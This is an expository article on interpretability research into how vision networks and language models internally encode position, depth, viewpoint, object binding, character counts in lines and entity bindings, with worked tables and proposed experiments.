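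Because a convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, shifting a picture by ten pixels also shifts the pattern in a full-resolution feature map by ten pixels, except near the borders. The channel shows what kind of pattern is present, and the row and column show where it is in the picture. This pixel-centred layout comes from the architecture and exists even before training, when the weights are random, so it is not evidence about what the activity represents after training.

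Since every position gets the same treatment, a filter's response should not reveal where in the picture it is. But most of these networks use zero padding, a border of zeros around the image that lets filters cover the outermost pixels. Suppose a row of seven pixels all have the value 1, and each layer adds every value to its two neighbours:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
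| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input is uniform, but after three layers each value reveals the distance to the nearest edge.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) measured this leak in VGG and ResNet, two networks trained to classify photographs. The researchers froze each network and trained a small readout to turn its activity into a ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right, whatever the image showed. The correlation between the readout's output and the true ramp was 0.74 for VGG and 0.93 for ResNet. A readout that received only the image scored 0.01. The networks' scores were even higher for plain black images, which contain no objects that could indicate position. Removing VGG's padding reduced its correlation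 on photographs to 0.38.

In a follow-up study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues also concluded that zero padding drives networks to encode position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found position information in the pattern of activity across channels, where it survives even when the network averages each channel over the whole grid. The channels can therefore carry some information about where things are as well as what they are. But these positions are still relative to the border of the picture, so they change whenever the camera turns.

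### Position in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. In the standard design, it then adds a vector that stands for the patch's position:

token = patch content + position vector.

Each layer uses an operation called attention to update every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. Shuffling the tokens in memory after adding the position vectors would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. But changing a patch's position vector, while keeping its pixels the same, would make the later layers process it as if it came from another place in the image.

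*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) points out that without position information, the network could not distinguish identical patches in the same image. Attention can also carry information between tokens, so a token that started as the top left patch may later contain information about an object on the right. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which places a late transformer token carries information about, whereas a convolutional layer fixes which pixels can affect each unit.

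### What a single image leaves open

The viewing conditions for a photograph include the camera's pose (its position and orientation). If someone moved a room and everything in it, including the camera, ten metres north, the photograph would stay the same. A network that receives only this image can represent an object's direction and depth relative to the camera, but the image doesn't determine the object's position in the world.

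Even depth is uncertain, because a doll's house photographed from nearby can look like a real house photographed from farther away. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) ran into this scale ambiguity in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* when they tried to estimate the depth of isolated objects from networks' activity. Models trained to predict absolute depth predicted each object's average depth and missed the detail, so the researchers rescaled the depths to run from 0 to 1.

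Other views of the same scene can show how the cameras were placed relative to one another. Data from a positioning system can directly give a camera's pose in the world. A network can also use regularities, for example by estimating the camera's tilt from the horizon or guessing the city from a famous building. Such guesses fail when the regularity doesn't hold, as when the building is a replica in another country.

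### Naming units from their favourite crops

Researchers often name a unit by collecting the image crops that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Suppose all the crops show wheels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a truck wheel 1 m across spans about 40 pixels at a distance of 12.5 m. A toy wheel 4 cm across spans the same number of pixels at 0.5 m. The crops therefore don't show whether the unit responds most strongly to a particular real size. If the display enlarges every crop to the same size, they also don't show which size in pixels activates it most.

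Top-activating crops show only the peak of a unit's tuning curve. They also come from photographs, and photographers choose how large things appear and where. A name such as "distant truck wheel" might therefore describe the photographs better than the unit. To test the name, an experimenter has to vary the wheel's size, distance and position separately.

### A test with rendered scenes

Computer graphics make this possible. In a simple camera model, an object at an angle θ from the camera's axis appears *f* tan θ pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 500, panning the camera by 10° moves the image of a central object by 500 × tan 10°, or about 88 pixels.

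Suppose a unit responds most to a chair in the centre of the image. The experimenter first moves the chair while the camera stays still, to measure the unit's tuning curve for position. The experimenter then returns the chair to its original place and pans the camera 10° to the right, which moves the chair's image 88 pixels to the left. A unit tuned to pixel position will now respond less, and will recover only if the chair also moves 10° to the right. Its shift index, calculated with camera angle in place of gaze, is 1. A unit tuned to the chair's place in the room will keep responding after the camera pans.

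The last step changes the chair's distance while keeping its image the same size. A chair half a metre wide at 5 m spans about 50 pixels, and so does a chair one metre wide at 10 m. The table compares units tuned to pixels with units tuned to properties of the room.

| Change from the starting view | Chair's image | Unit tuned to pixels | Unit tuned to the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair moves 10° right | 88 pixels right of centre | response changes | response changes |
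| Camera pans 10° right | 88 pixels left of centre | response changes | same response |
| Chair is twice as far away and twice as wide | same size | same response | changes if tuned to real size or distance |
| Chair is twice as far away and equally wide | half the size | changes if tuned to image size | same response if tuned to real size |

A pan shifts objects by different numbers of pixels. An object that starts 20° to the right moves from 182 to 88 pixels from the centre, a shift of 94 pixels rather than 88, so the experimenter should calculate each object's position on the pixel grid. A pan also shifts the background, so it is worth repeating the test with several backgrounds. On a blank background, the near chair and the larger, more distant one would produce practically the same image, and no network could tell them apart. The scene therefore needs a floor, shadows or other cues to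 distance, and the experimenter should also vary these cues without the chair.

Zooming, unlike eye movements, can separate the pixel reading from the camera-centred scene reading, as the prism does for the eye. If the focal length doubles to 1,000 pixels, the image of an object 10° off the axis moves from 88 to 176 pixels from the centre. A unit tuned to 88 pixels will now respond best to an object about 5° off the axis, while a unit tuned to direction relative to the camera will still respond best to one at 10°. A unit can show this second result only if the picture contains enough clues to the focal length.

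The units may jointly encode scene position even if no single unit is tuned to it. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to predict scene position from the network's activity, can test for this. The probe needs a control because it may learn the task through its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the same probe learns arbitrary labels. If it learns these equally well, its success on the real labels shows little about the network. Another control is to give the probe simple image measurements instead of the network's activity. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) used this kind of control to measure how much geometric information a network carried beyond low-level image cues.

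The final step is an interchange intervention, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as replacing the activity at one stage with activity from a different input and observing the output. A suitable pair of images would show the chair at the same pixels but in different places in the room, because the chair and the camera had both turned by 10°. If the units code only pixel position, swapping their activity should not change where the network places the chair. If they code position in the room, and later layers use it, the network should place the chair where it was in the image that supplied the activity.

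### Depth inside image models

Early work on scene content in image networks concentrated on depth. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which creates a picture by gradually removing noise. They trained linear probes to predict which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each part of the scene was. They got the correct answers by running other networks on the finished pictures.

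For the main object, the probe's average overlap score was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a best score of 0.30 from a network with random weights. The typical depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random network. The main object's outline was already readable at the second of 15 steps, when the picture still looked like noise.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted the network's activity until the probe placed the object 90 to 120 pixels away both horizontally and vertically. The network usually drew the object near its new position. The median overlap with the requested outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. Shifting the depth map in the same way reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Later processing therefore uses this activity, or something closely linked to it.

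These edits moved things across the picture, so they don't separate position in the image from position in the scene. In another test, the researchers added a second object and increased its depth, and the network drew it farther away. But they had also made the object smaller in the requested depth map to keep the perspective correct, so its smaller size in the picture is not independent evidence of depth. They made these edits by hand and did not measure the effect over the whole test set.

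El Banani and colleagues compared a wider range of models, using a probe more flexible than a linear one. Depth and surface orientation were easiest to read from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with Stable Diffusion close behind. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, seemed to capture only rough rules such as "floor pixels are close".

The researchers also tested whether the features of a point on a surface stayed similar enough to identify it from another viewpoint. Matching worked well for small changes in viewpoint but very poorly for large ones. The models tended to match parts of the same kind regardless of the object's overall pose. So a network can encode depth relative to the camera without giving each point features that stay constant as the camera moves. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) cautions that depth and consistency across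 views may not be the best measures of three-dimensional content.

### Moving the camera without moving the pixels

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) used rendered scenes to rule out image position as an explanation. Each of the 48 scenes contained a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, the renderer adjusted the camera's aim and focal length to keep the centres of both spheres at exactly the same pixels. Perspective, shading and shadows still changed. Ding trained linear probes on eight frozen models to predict the camera's viewing direction relative to the spheres.

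On new scenes with familiar camera positions, the probes were accurate to within a few degrees, where chance would give an error of 90°. A small network given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows was also accurate to within a few degrees, so accuracy on familiar positions does not show that the models held anything beyond these cues. The results diverged when the camera moved outside the range used to train the probes.

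| Source of the prediction | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the eight models | 2.1–4.5° | 6.2–8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Measurements of outlines and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

The models therefore encode viewing direction in a form that generalises better than the obvious measurements. Ding notes that other image cues could still explain this if they varied with direction in the same way in every scene. Generalisation was much worse for some shapes, such as cylinders. With scanned household objects, the models did not encode direction in a form shared across scenes.

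Ding also intervened in PixArt-α, an image generator. Removing the two dimensions that best encoded direction raised the error at the next block of layers from 7° to 37°, while removing other dimensions with at least as much variation raised it only to 9°. But when Ding tried to rotate the view in generated pictures by 90° or 180°, the view moved by at most 7°, and the edits mainly changed the spheres and their surroundings.

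The contrast with Stable Diffusion probably comes partly from how much of the picture each edit reached. Chen and colleagues edited a map that covered the whole scene. Ding's probe read direction at the spheres, and nearly half of its influence on the picture fell on the 5% that the spheres occupied. The floor, shadows and background also show the viewpoint, and the edits hardly changed them. Later layers can therefore carry information derived from a code for direction without that code controlling the viewpoint of the whole picture.

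### Networks that combine several views

Networks that receive several photographs of one scene can overcome part of the camera-pose limit. DUSt3R takes two photographs and assigns each pixel a 3D point, in coordinates centred on the first camera. VGGT accepts more photographs and also estimates the camera poses. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) explains that VGGT has special tokens that mark the first photograph as the reference. A related model, π³, learns the camera poses relative to one another. These coordinates do not give the scene's location on Earth.

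Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, trained probes to read three-dimensional points from individual patches at successive stages of DUSt3R. The first photograph's geometry was already good when the two photographs' representations began to exchange information. The second photograph's points started in the wrong place and moved towards the right one over the following stages. Each patch kept its place in the pixel grid throughout, so that place alone could not have revealed which point the patch's activity specified. The researchers needed nonlinear probes to get interpretable results, so the position was not explicit for a linear readout.

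DUSt3R could align the photographs by computing a single pose for the second camera and applying it to every patch. Stary and colleagues blocked attention to a few tokens that seemed likely to distribute such a pose, but the network still placed the points correctly. This is evidence that those tokens do not distribute a shared pose, though one could still be spread across many tokens. Some of the network's attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention layer, linked matching patches in the two photographs.

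Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, tested the role of these matches. Given a point in one photograph, the matching point in the other must lie on a particular line, which depends on the cameras' relative pose and their lenses. The fundamental matrix *F* summarises this constraint. If **x**₁ and **x**₂ are the positions of the same point in the two images, written as (column, row, 1), then

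**x**₂ᵀ*F***x**₁ = 0.

The researchers could recover *F* from the activity of DUSt3R, VGGT and a third model, Depth Anything 3. In VGGT, *F* became recoverable around layers 12 to 14, just after many attention heads began to match points. Disabling four matching heads in a single layer substantially degraded VGGT's geometry, while disabling heads in random early or late layers had little effect.

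VGGT learned to predict camera poses and lens settings, from which one can calculate *F*, so finding *F* near the output is unsurprising even though it was not a training target. The interventions are more informative because they show that the matching heads contribute to the result. The researchers acknowledge that these heads may also do other things.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) gives further evidence that information about relative pose depends on comparing views. Linear probes detected when VGGT's pose estimate was badly wrong, ranking a failure above a success 93.5% of the time. This signal was absent from the part of the network that processes each image separately and appeared partway through the layers that combine views.

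More views do not always determine the camera poses. Bratulić and colleagues rendered identical objects arranged in a circle. With uneven lighting, VGGT did better than conventional methods, apparently because it used subtle cues to tell the objects apart. When both the objects and the lighting were fully symmetrical, every method failed because several camera arrangements could have produced the same pictures.

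### Objects that have left the picture

An object that has left the picture no longer has a pixel position, so a video model that still carries its location must encode it in some other way. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, ran ten frozen models on video from a camera moving through indoor scenes. They then trained probes to predict the direction from the final camera position to an object that had gone out of view.

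The average error was 33° for the multi-view geometry model Fast3R, 36° for the video model VideoMAE and 65° for DINOv2. Fast3R may have had an advantage, because its training data included some of the test scenes. DINOv2 described the visible scene much better than VideoMAE did, but this did not help it locate unseen objects. Across the models, accuracy on unseen objects correlated with how well a probe could read the camera's pose (rank correlation 0.76). This makes sense, since locating an unseen object requires relating the current view to an earlier one.

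The probe may have computed some of this itself by combining the object's earlier position with the camera's movement. The researchers also processed each stretch of video separately, so the result does not show that a model continuously updates a map. The evidence that such information could guide action is also weak. The researchers trained another probe to choose movements towards a goal. Changing the goal changed the predicted movement by 30 to 46°, but supplying the correct goal did not reliably improve progress.

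Tracking a visible object is also different from keeping track of a hidden one. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested video world models, which predict what comes next in a video, with a ball that disappeared from view. When the rest of the frame stayed visible, the ball was gone from the predictions within 0.8 seconds by the study's main measure, though a weaker trace of its position remained.

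### Which patches belong to the same object

Besides locating features, a network may represent which of them belong together. Li and colleagues trained probes to decide whether two image patches came from the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% with the large version of DINOv2 and 82.9% with CLIP, but only 76.3% with MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. All three models are vision transformers, so this information seems to depend on training as well as design. Removing the information from the network's activations worsened performance on downstream tasks, which suggests that the network uses it.

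Li and colleagues found that the probe worked much better when it multiplied features of the two patches than when it added a score for each. They took this as evidence about the form of the network's code. But an additive probe would do poorly no matter how the network represented objects, for the same reason that an additive population cannot form a map of scene position. If the patches of one object are coded −1 and those of another +1, no additive score can be high for both matching pairs and low for both mixed ones.

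The signal may also follow groups of features in the image rather than whole objects in the scene. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that probes were less likely to link two patches of the same object the farther apart the patches were, though the probability levelled off above zero. Binding was also weaker for large objects and less reliable at separating two objects of the same class.

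A rendered scene could show whether this limit depends on distance in the image or on the object's real size. Moving a table twice as far away halves the number of pixels between its ends but leaves the table the same length. If the limit is set in pixels, the probe should link the two ends more often when the table is farther away.

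## Testing features in language models

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. The sequence corresponds to the retina or the pixel grid. Each token reaches the model as a number from a fixed vocabulary, so the input doesn't explicitly include a word's spelling, its length or where it would fall on a page. Attention passes information between tokens, as in a vision transformer, but in these models only from earlier tokens to later ones. Activity at the last token can therefore be about anything in the preceding text.

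Researchers call what they find in this activity "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes means an internal component (a vehicle), such as a direction in the space of possible activity, and sometimes a property of the input (a content), such as positive sentiment. This section uses "feature" to mean the internal component, which leaves open what the feature is about.

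### Four levels instead of two

Suppose a text reads "The red box holds the key. The blue box holds the pen." A feature that is active at the end of it could concern token positions, the layout of the characters on the page, the situation the text describes, or real boxes in a real room. Different changes separate these levels:

| Change | Token positions | Layout | Described situation | Real boxes |
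|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the same characters into different tokens | change | same | same | same |
| Reverse the two sentences | change | change | same | same |
| Replace "key" with "cup" | same | same | change | same |
| Someone takes the real key out of the box | same | same | same | change |

The scene, the viewing conditions and the optics together determine a camera's image, but no similar rule connects the world to a text. Two people can describe the same boxes in different words, and a sentence about boxes can come from a mistake, a lie or a novel. Calling a language model's feature "distal" therefore means little without specifying what it represents beyond the text.

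If someone moves the key but the text stays the same, the model receives the same input, so its activity doesn't change. Tuning curves can help separate the first three levels, but the fourth, in the bottom row, needs other evidence, such as what makes an answer correct.

### Counting characters in a line

Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to estimate whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer Anthropic, does this. In their main example, the text wraps at 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. When the next word should be "tin", which fits, the model predicts "tin".

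The researchers first trained probes and swapped activity, but made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a fusion of token position and line width. They then used a method that breaks the model's activity into ten million features, and traced which ones influenced the prediction in the "aluminum" text. Of two features on the last word before the gap, one seemed to respond at 35 to 55 characters into a line and the other at 45 to 65.

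Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count, which gives a tuning curve for position in the line. Ten features had smooth, overlapping curves that peaked at different counts and grew wider at higher counts. Together these features work like a feature map whose coordinate is the number of characters since the last line break.

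After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The model therefore doesn't store the count as a single quantity that grows along the line. With only one dimension, the activity would have to become very large at high counts, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart.

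The extra dimensions also make it easier to compare the count with the width of the line, which is represented by a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head responds most when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left.

### Equal characters, unequal tokens

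In ordinary prose, the number of characters and the number of tokens rise together, so a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other. To separate them, an experimenter can compare lines like these made-up ones, assuming that each word is one token along with the space before it:

| Line so far | Characters | Tokens | Tokens × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old cat sat by the warm fire | 32 | 8 | 32 |
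| international telecommunications | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| I am on it so we go up | 22 | 8 | 32 |

A feature tuned to 32 characters should respond equally to the first two lines and less to the third, while one tuned to eight tokens should respond equally to the first and third and less to the second. The experimenter should keep the earlier lines and the expected next word the same throughout, and needs many such comparisons because a line of two very long words is unusual in other ways.

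The last column estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens by four, a typical token length. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in the model's first layer start with roughly this estimate, then adjust it according to whether the tokens are longer or shorter than average. They can do this because the model's learned vector for each token contains information about the token's length. The next layer refines the result. The five main heads in the first layer predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

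A feature that used a partly corrected estimate would fall between the two readings. Suppose it responded to the second line as if the line had 26 characters. The shortcut gives 8 and the true count is 32, so the response would be 18/24, or 75%, of the way from the shortcut to the true count. Like an intermediate shift index, this figure would need checking on other lines.

A line's character count, even if exact, doesn't determine its printed width. In most printed fonts, "illicit" takes up less room than "mammoth", although both have seven letters. Gurnee and colleagues note that a model could in principle infer that a document used such a font and count pixels instead of characters. Testing the model on text wrapped by printed width would show which it counts.

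### Changing the count without changing the text

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether later processing uses the count. In an early layer, they removed the dimensions that carried it, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed a random set of dimensions. In the "aluminum" text, they subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for a different one. Doing this in six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line, although the text was the same.

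The model can also miscount. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark places where a count may need to restart. In such files, some attention heads that normally link each line break to the previous one link it to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted these characters into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads responded to them, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character insertions they tried, most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. Those that reduced it greatly mostly came from code or were other kinds of delimiter.

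If the activity represents the number of characters between line breaks, it was wrong. If it represents the distance from whatever marker the heads have picked out, it was correct, and the model's mistake was to use that distance as a line length. The first reading fits the count's role better, since the model's later stages use the count to predict line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues describe three features that respond at about 20 to 45 characters into a line. The first does so at every line width, the second responds more strongly in wide lines, and the third responds mainly when the line is nearly full. Like a gain field, the second and third depend on a variable besides position in the line. Someone who tested only one line width could give all three the same label.

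A model can have a neater internal curve for character counts and still count less accurately. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared versions of a model given different extra training. The version trained directly on line breaking had an error of 4.6 characters, while a version trained to match an idealised helix had an error of 7.3. Yet over counts from 20 to 300, the helix-trained version's character-count curve had the better alignment score, with an *R*² of 0.34 compared with 0.19.

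### Order of mention or described relation

A feature that tracks character counts represents more than the tokens, but only the layout of the text. A feature used for entity binding, which is keeping track of what goes with what, could represent the situation that the text describes. Given the text about the two boxes, a model can identify what is in the red one. It might do this by matching the first box mentioned with the first object mentioned, or by using the relation that the text describes.

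Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that a model attaches the same internal label, or "binding ID", to a name and its country. To test whether the pairing depended on token positions, they altered the signals that encode each token's position, so that the activity for the two names swapped places. If position had determined the pairing, the model's answers should have switched too, but they hardly changed.

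They also estimated the average difference between the activity for the first and second items, and used it to swap the two countries' labels. The share of answers that matched the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they swapped the names' labels as well, so that the two changes cancelled out, the share returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

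This shows that the model doesn't pair the items by token position once it has attached the labels. But the labels could still record order of mention, since Feng and Steinhardt number them by the order in which the pairs appear. Labels taken from a text that listed all the names before all the countries also worked in the original kind of text. With three pairs, they gave 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original labels and 33% expected by chance. The labels therefore don't depend on a name and its country sharing a sentence, but this test doesn't rule out order of mention, because the first name still went with the first country.

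Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts that separate order of mention from other routes to the answer. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the activity at the last token of the second text and put it in the same place in the first. The model's answer then reveals what that activity carried:

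| What the transferred activity specifies | Predicted answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair mentioned | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

In ordinary text, the first three would all lead to the same answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

The researchers found all three in nine models from three families. In lists of 20 groups, order of mention mostly determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers from gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the specified position, which suggests that the model represented the position only roughly.

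A model needs a pointer to the answer because attention only carries information forward. In "Tim loves tea", it can carry "Tim" forward to "tea", but it can't carry "tea" back to "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", the activity at "Tim" contains nothing that matches "tea", so the model must use the pointer to find "Tim". To distinguish a pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the first. Activity transferred just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to, but activity transferred one layer later did.

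The researchers then predicted the answers by giving each group in the list a score:

score = position term + partner bonus + pointer bonus.

The position term is a bell-shaped curve centred on the specified position and is wider for positions in the middle of the list. Each bonus goes to a single group. The resulting predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating every group as equally likely, because they put all the probability on one group while the model's answers were more spread out. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position reduced the score to 0.85.

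The balance also changes with text length. When filler sentences added up to 10,000 tokens, the partner signal weakened, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A result from a short list may therefore not apply to a long document.

A model that finds the partner named in the question still may not represent the described situation. The text states each pairing directly, so the model could be retrieving words that occurred together. A better test would change the situation without naming the new pairs. After the sentences about the boxes, one version could add "Ann then swapped the contents of the two boxes" and another "Ann then admired the contents of the two boxes". Suppose activity from the first version makes the model place the pen in the red box, while activity from the second makes it place the key there. The original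 wording alone can't explain that difference, so the model has combined the original pairs with the swap.

### Mine or yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) provide an earlier example of a model that tracks a situation it is never given directly. They trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and used probes to look for the board state in its activity. Linear probes did poorly when the labels were "black" and "white", although nonlinear probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked well if the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

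| Player to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | yours |
| White | yours | mine |

The two ways of labelling the discs are like two coordinate frames. A disc keeps its colour when the turn passes to the other player, but "mine" becomes "yours". Suppose the activity contains one signal for "mine or yours" and another for whose turn it is. To recover the colour, a readout has to combine them, because a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. A weighted sum can't do this, for the same reason that an additive population can't form a map of scene position. A linear readout can therefore recover "mine or yours" from these signals, but not colour. Someone who used a linear probe to test only for colour might have concluded that the model had no usable record of the board.

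### Labels drawn from activating text

Researchers, or other language models, often name a feature from the text examples that activate it most, just as they name image units from crops. This favours interpreting the feature as a description of the input, because the easiest thing to notice is usually a word or pattern that the examples share. The examples don't show how later layers use the feature.

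Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by reading the text that activated them. The differences became clear only when they measured the features on rewrapped text with known line widths and counts.

One group of these features responds when a line has ended early. If the line stopped nine characters short of the limit, the next word probably has about nine characters or more, since a shorter one would have fit. Such a feature could be labeled by its input, "the previous line ended nine characters early", or by its output, "the next word is long". Both labels can be accurate, but only the second explains how the feature helps the model predict the next token.

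A researcher can get an output-based description of a feature by strengthening it and seeing which tokens become more or less likely to come next. In *Enhancing automated interpretability with output-centric feature descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues proposed adding such descriptions to automated labelling. The line-breaking features show what these descriptions can add. One feature is active when the likely next word is too long for the space left. It makes a line break more likely and long words in general less likely. Making long words less likely is useful if the model is wrong about the next word, because whatever comes next still has to fit. Text collected from the ends of lines would be unlikely to reveal this second effect.

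An output-based description labels a feature by the text the model produces instead of the text it receives. If strengthening a feature makes "Paris" more likely, the feature could still be about either the city or the word.

### The world or only text?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text could not learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the people. Its replies seem sensible, but it has never connected words such as "coconut" with the objects they refer to.

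Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether relations between a language model's internal states might represent the world as a map represents a city. A map can do this because relations on the map match relations between streets. Researchers have found that the internal states of language models also mirror relations in the world. Similar colours have similar internal states, for example, and a linear probe can recover the locations of places from activity when a text mentions them.

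Williams warns that such a match is not enough to show that the model represents the world. Texts about colours and places also mirror relations in the world, so the model could be using the statistics of words, and the match with the world could be a side effect. To represent the world, the model would have to exploit the match in a way that explains its success. Whether it represents the world therefore depends on its task, as in Shea's theory.

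Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that has not been retrained still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the most likely word. This case is the bottom row of the table of levels, where the world changes but the text and the model's activity do not.

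Williams uses a model's training to decide between the two. The first stage rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting statement is true. Many models then go through a second stage that rewards answers people prefer, partly because the answers seem true or helpful. Williams argues that this stage can give a model tasks that involve getting facts about the world right. However, the reward tracks the facts only as well as the raters do, so raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would still approve of "Warsaw".

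The training task doesn't determine what each internal state is about, either. A model trained only to predict text could use facts about the world as an intermediate step. For instance, to imitate someone who knows little geography, it might first identify a country's correct capital and then change the answer. Conversely, a model trained to give true answers might reach them through word statistics.

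Williams therefore proposes adjusting the arrangement of a model's internal states to match either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The test needs cases in which the relations and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model has had only the first stage of training, performance should mean how well it predicts likely words. If it has also had the second stage, performance should mean how well it gives true answers.

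The closest study that Williams describes covers only part of this test. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the activity that two models produced for city names. Pushing it away from the values that matched the cities' real coordinates made the models worse at naming the right country, which is evidence that later layers use the activity. But the researchers did not make a comparable change based on word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

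Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, considers it unclear whether language models have states that they use according to what those states are about, rather than only statistical encodings, which capture regularities in training data. On Wu's account, such states can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation, not only in the eyes of an observer. If language models have none, they represent neither the world nor text in this stronger sense.

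Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that representations, rather than memorisation alone, drive some of what language models do. For Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether the states in language models represent text or the world.

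The character count is a good test of the difference. The model can use the count to break lines at many widths, and changing the count changes the prediction, so there is a strong case that it meets Yetman's conditions. It is less clear whether it meets Wu's, because when "@@" disrupts the count, an observer can see the error, but the experiments don't show that the model registers it. Even if the count is a representation by both standards, it represents a property of text, so it would refute the claim that language models represent only tokens, but not the claim that they represent only text.

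### How to word a claim about a feature

A claim about a feature should state the variable, the range of conditions, the readout and the intervention. The table lists these for the two best-supported examples.

| Part of the claim | Line breaking | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | characters since the last line break | order of mention, partner named in the question, and a pointer to the answer |
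| Conditions | Claude 3.5 Haiku; prose wrapped at 15 to 150 characters | gemma-2-2b-it; lists of 20 groups |
| Readout | weighted sum of activity after layer 1, with an *R*² of 0.985 | three signals fitted to the output, with a similarity of 0.95 |
| Intervention | changing the average activity in six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line in one text | replacing the activity at the last token changed which item the model named |

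The line-breaking result could be reported carefully as: "In prose wrapped at 15 to 150 characters, a linear readout of activity in the model's early layers recovers the number of characters since the last line break. Changing this activity in one text changed whether the model predicted a line break." Saying that the model "knows where it is on the page" omits these conditions and implies that it tracks printed width, which nobody tested.

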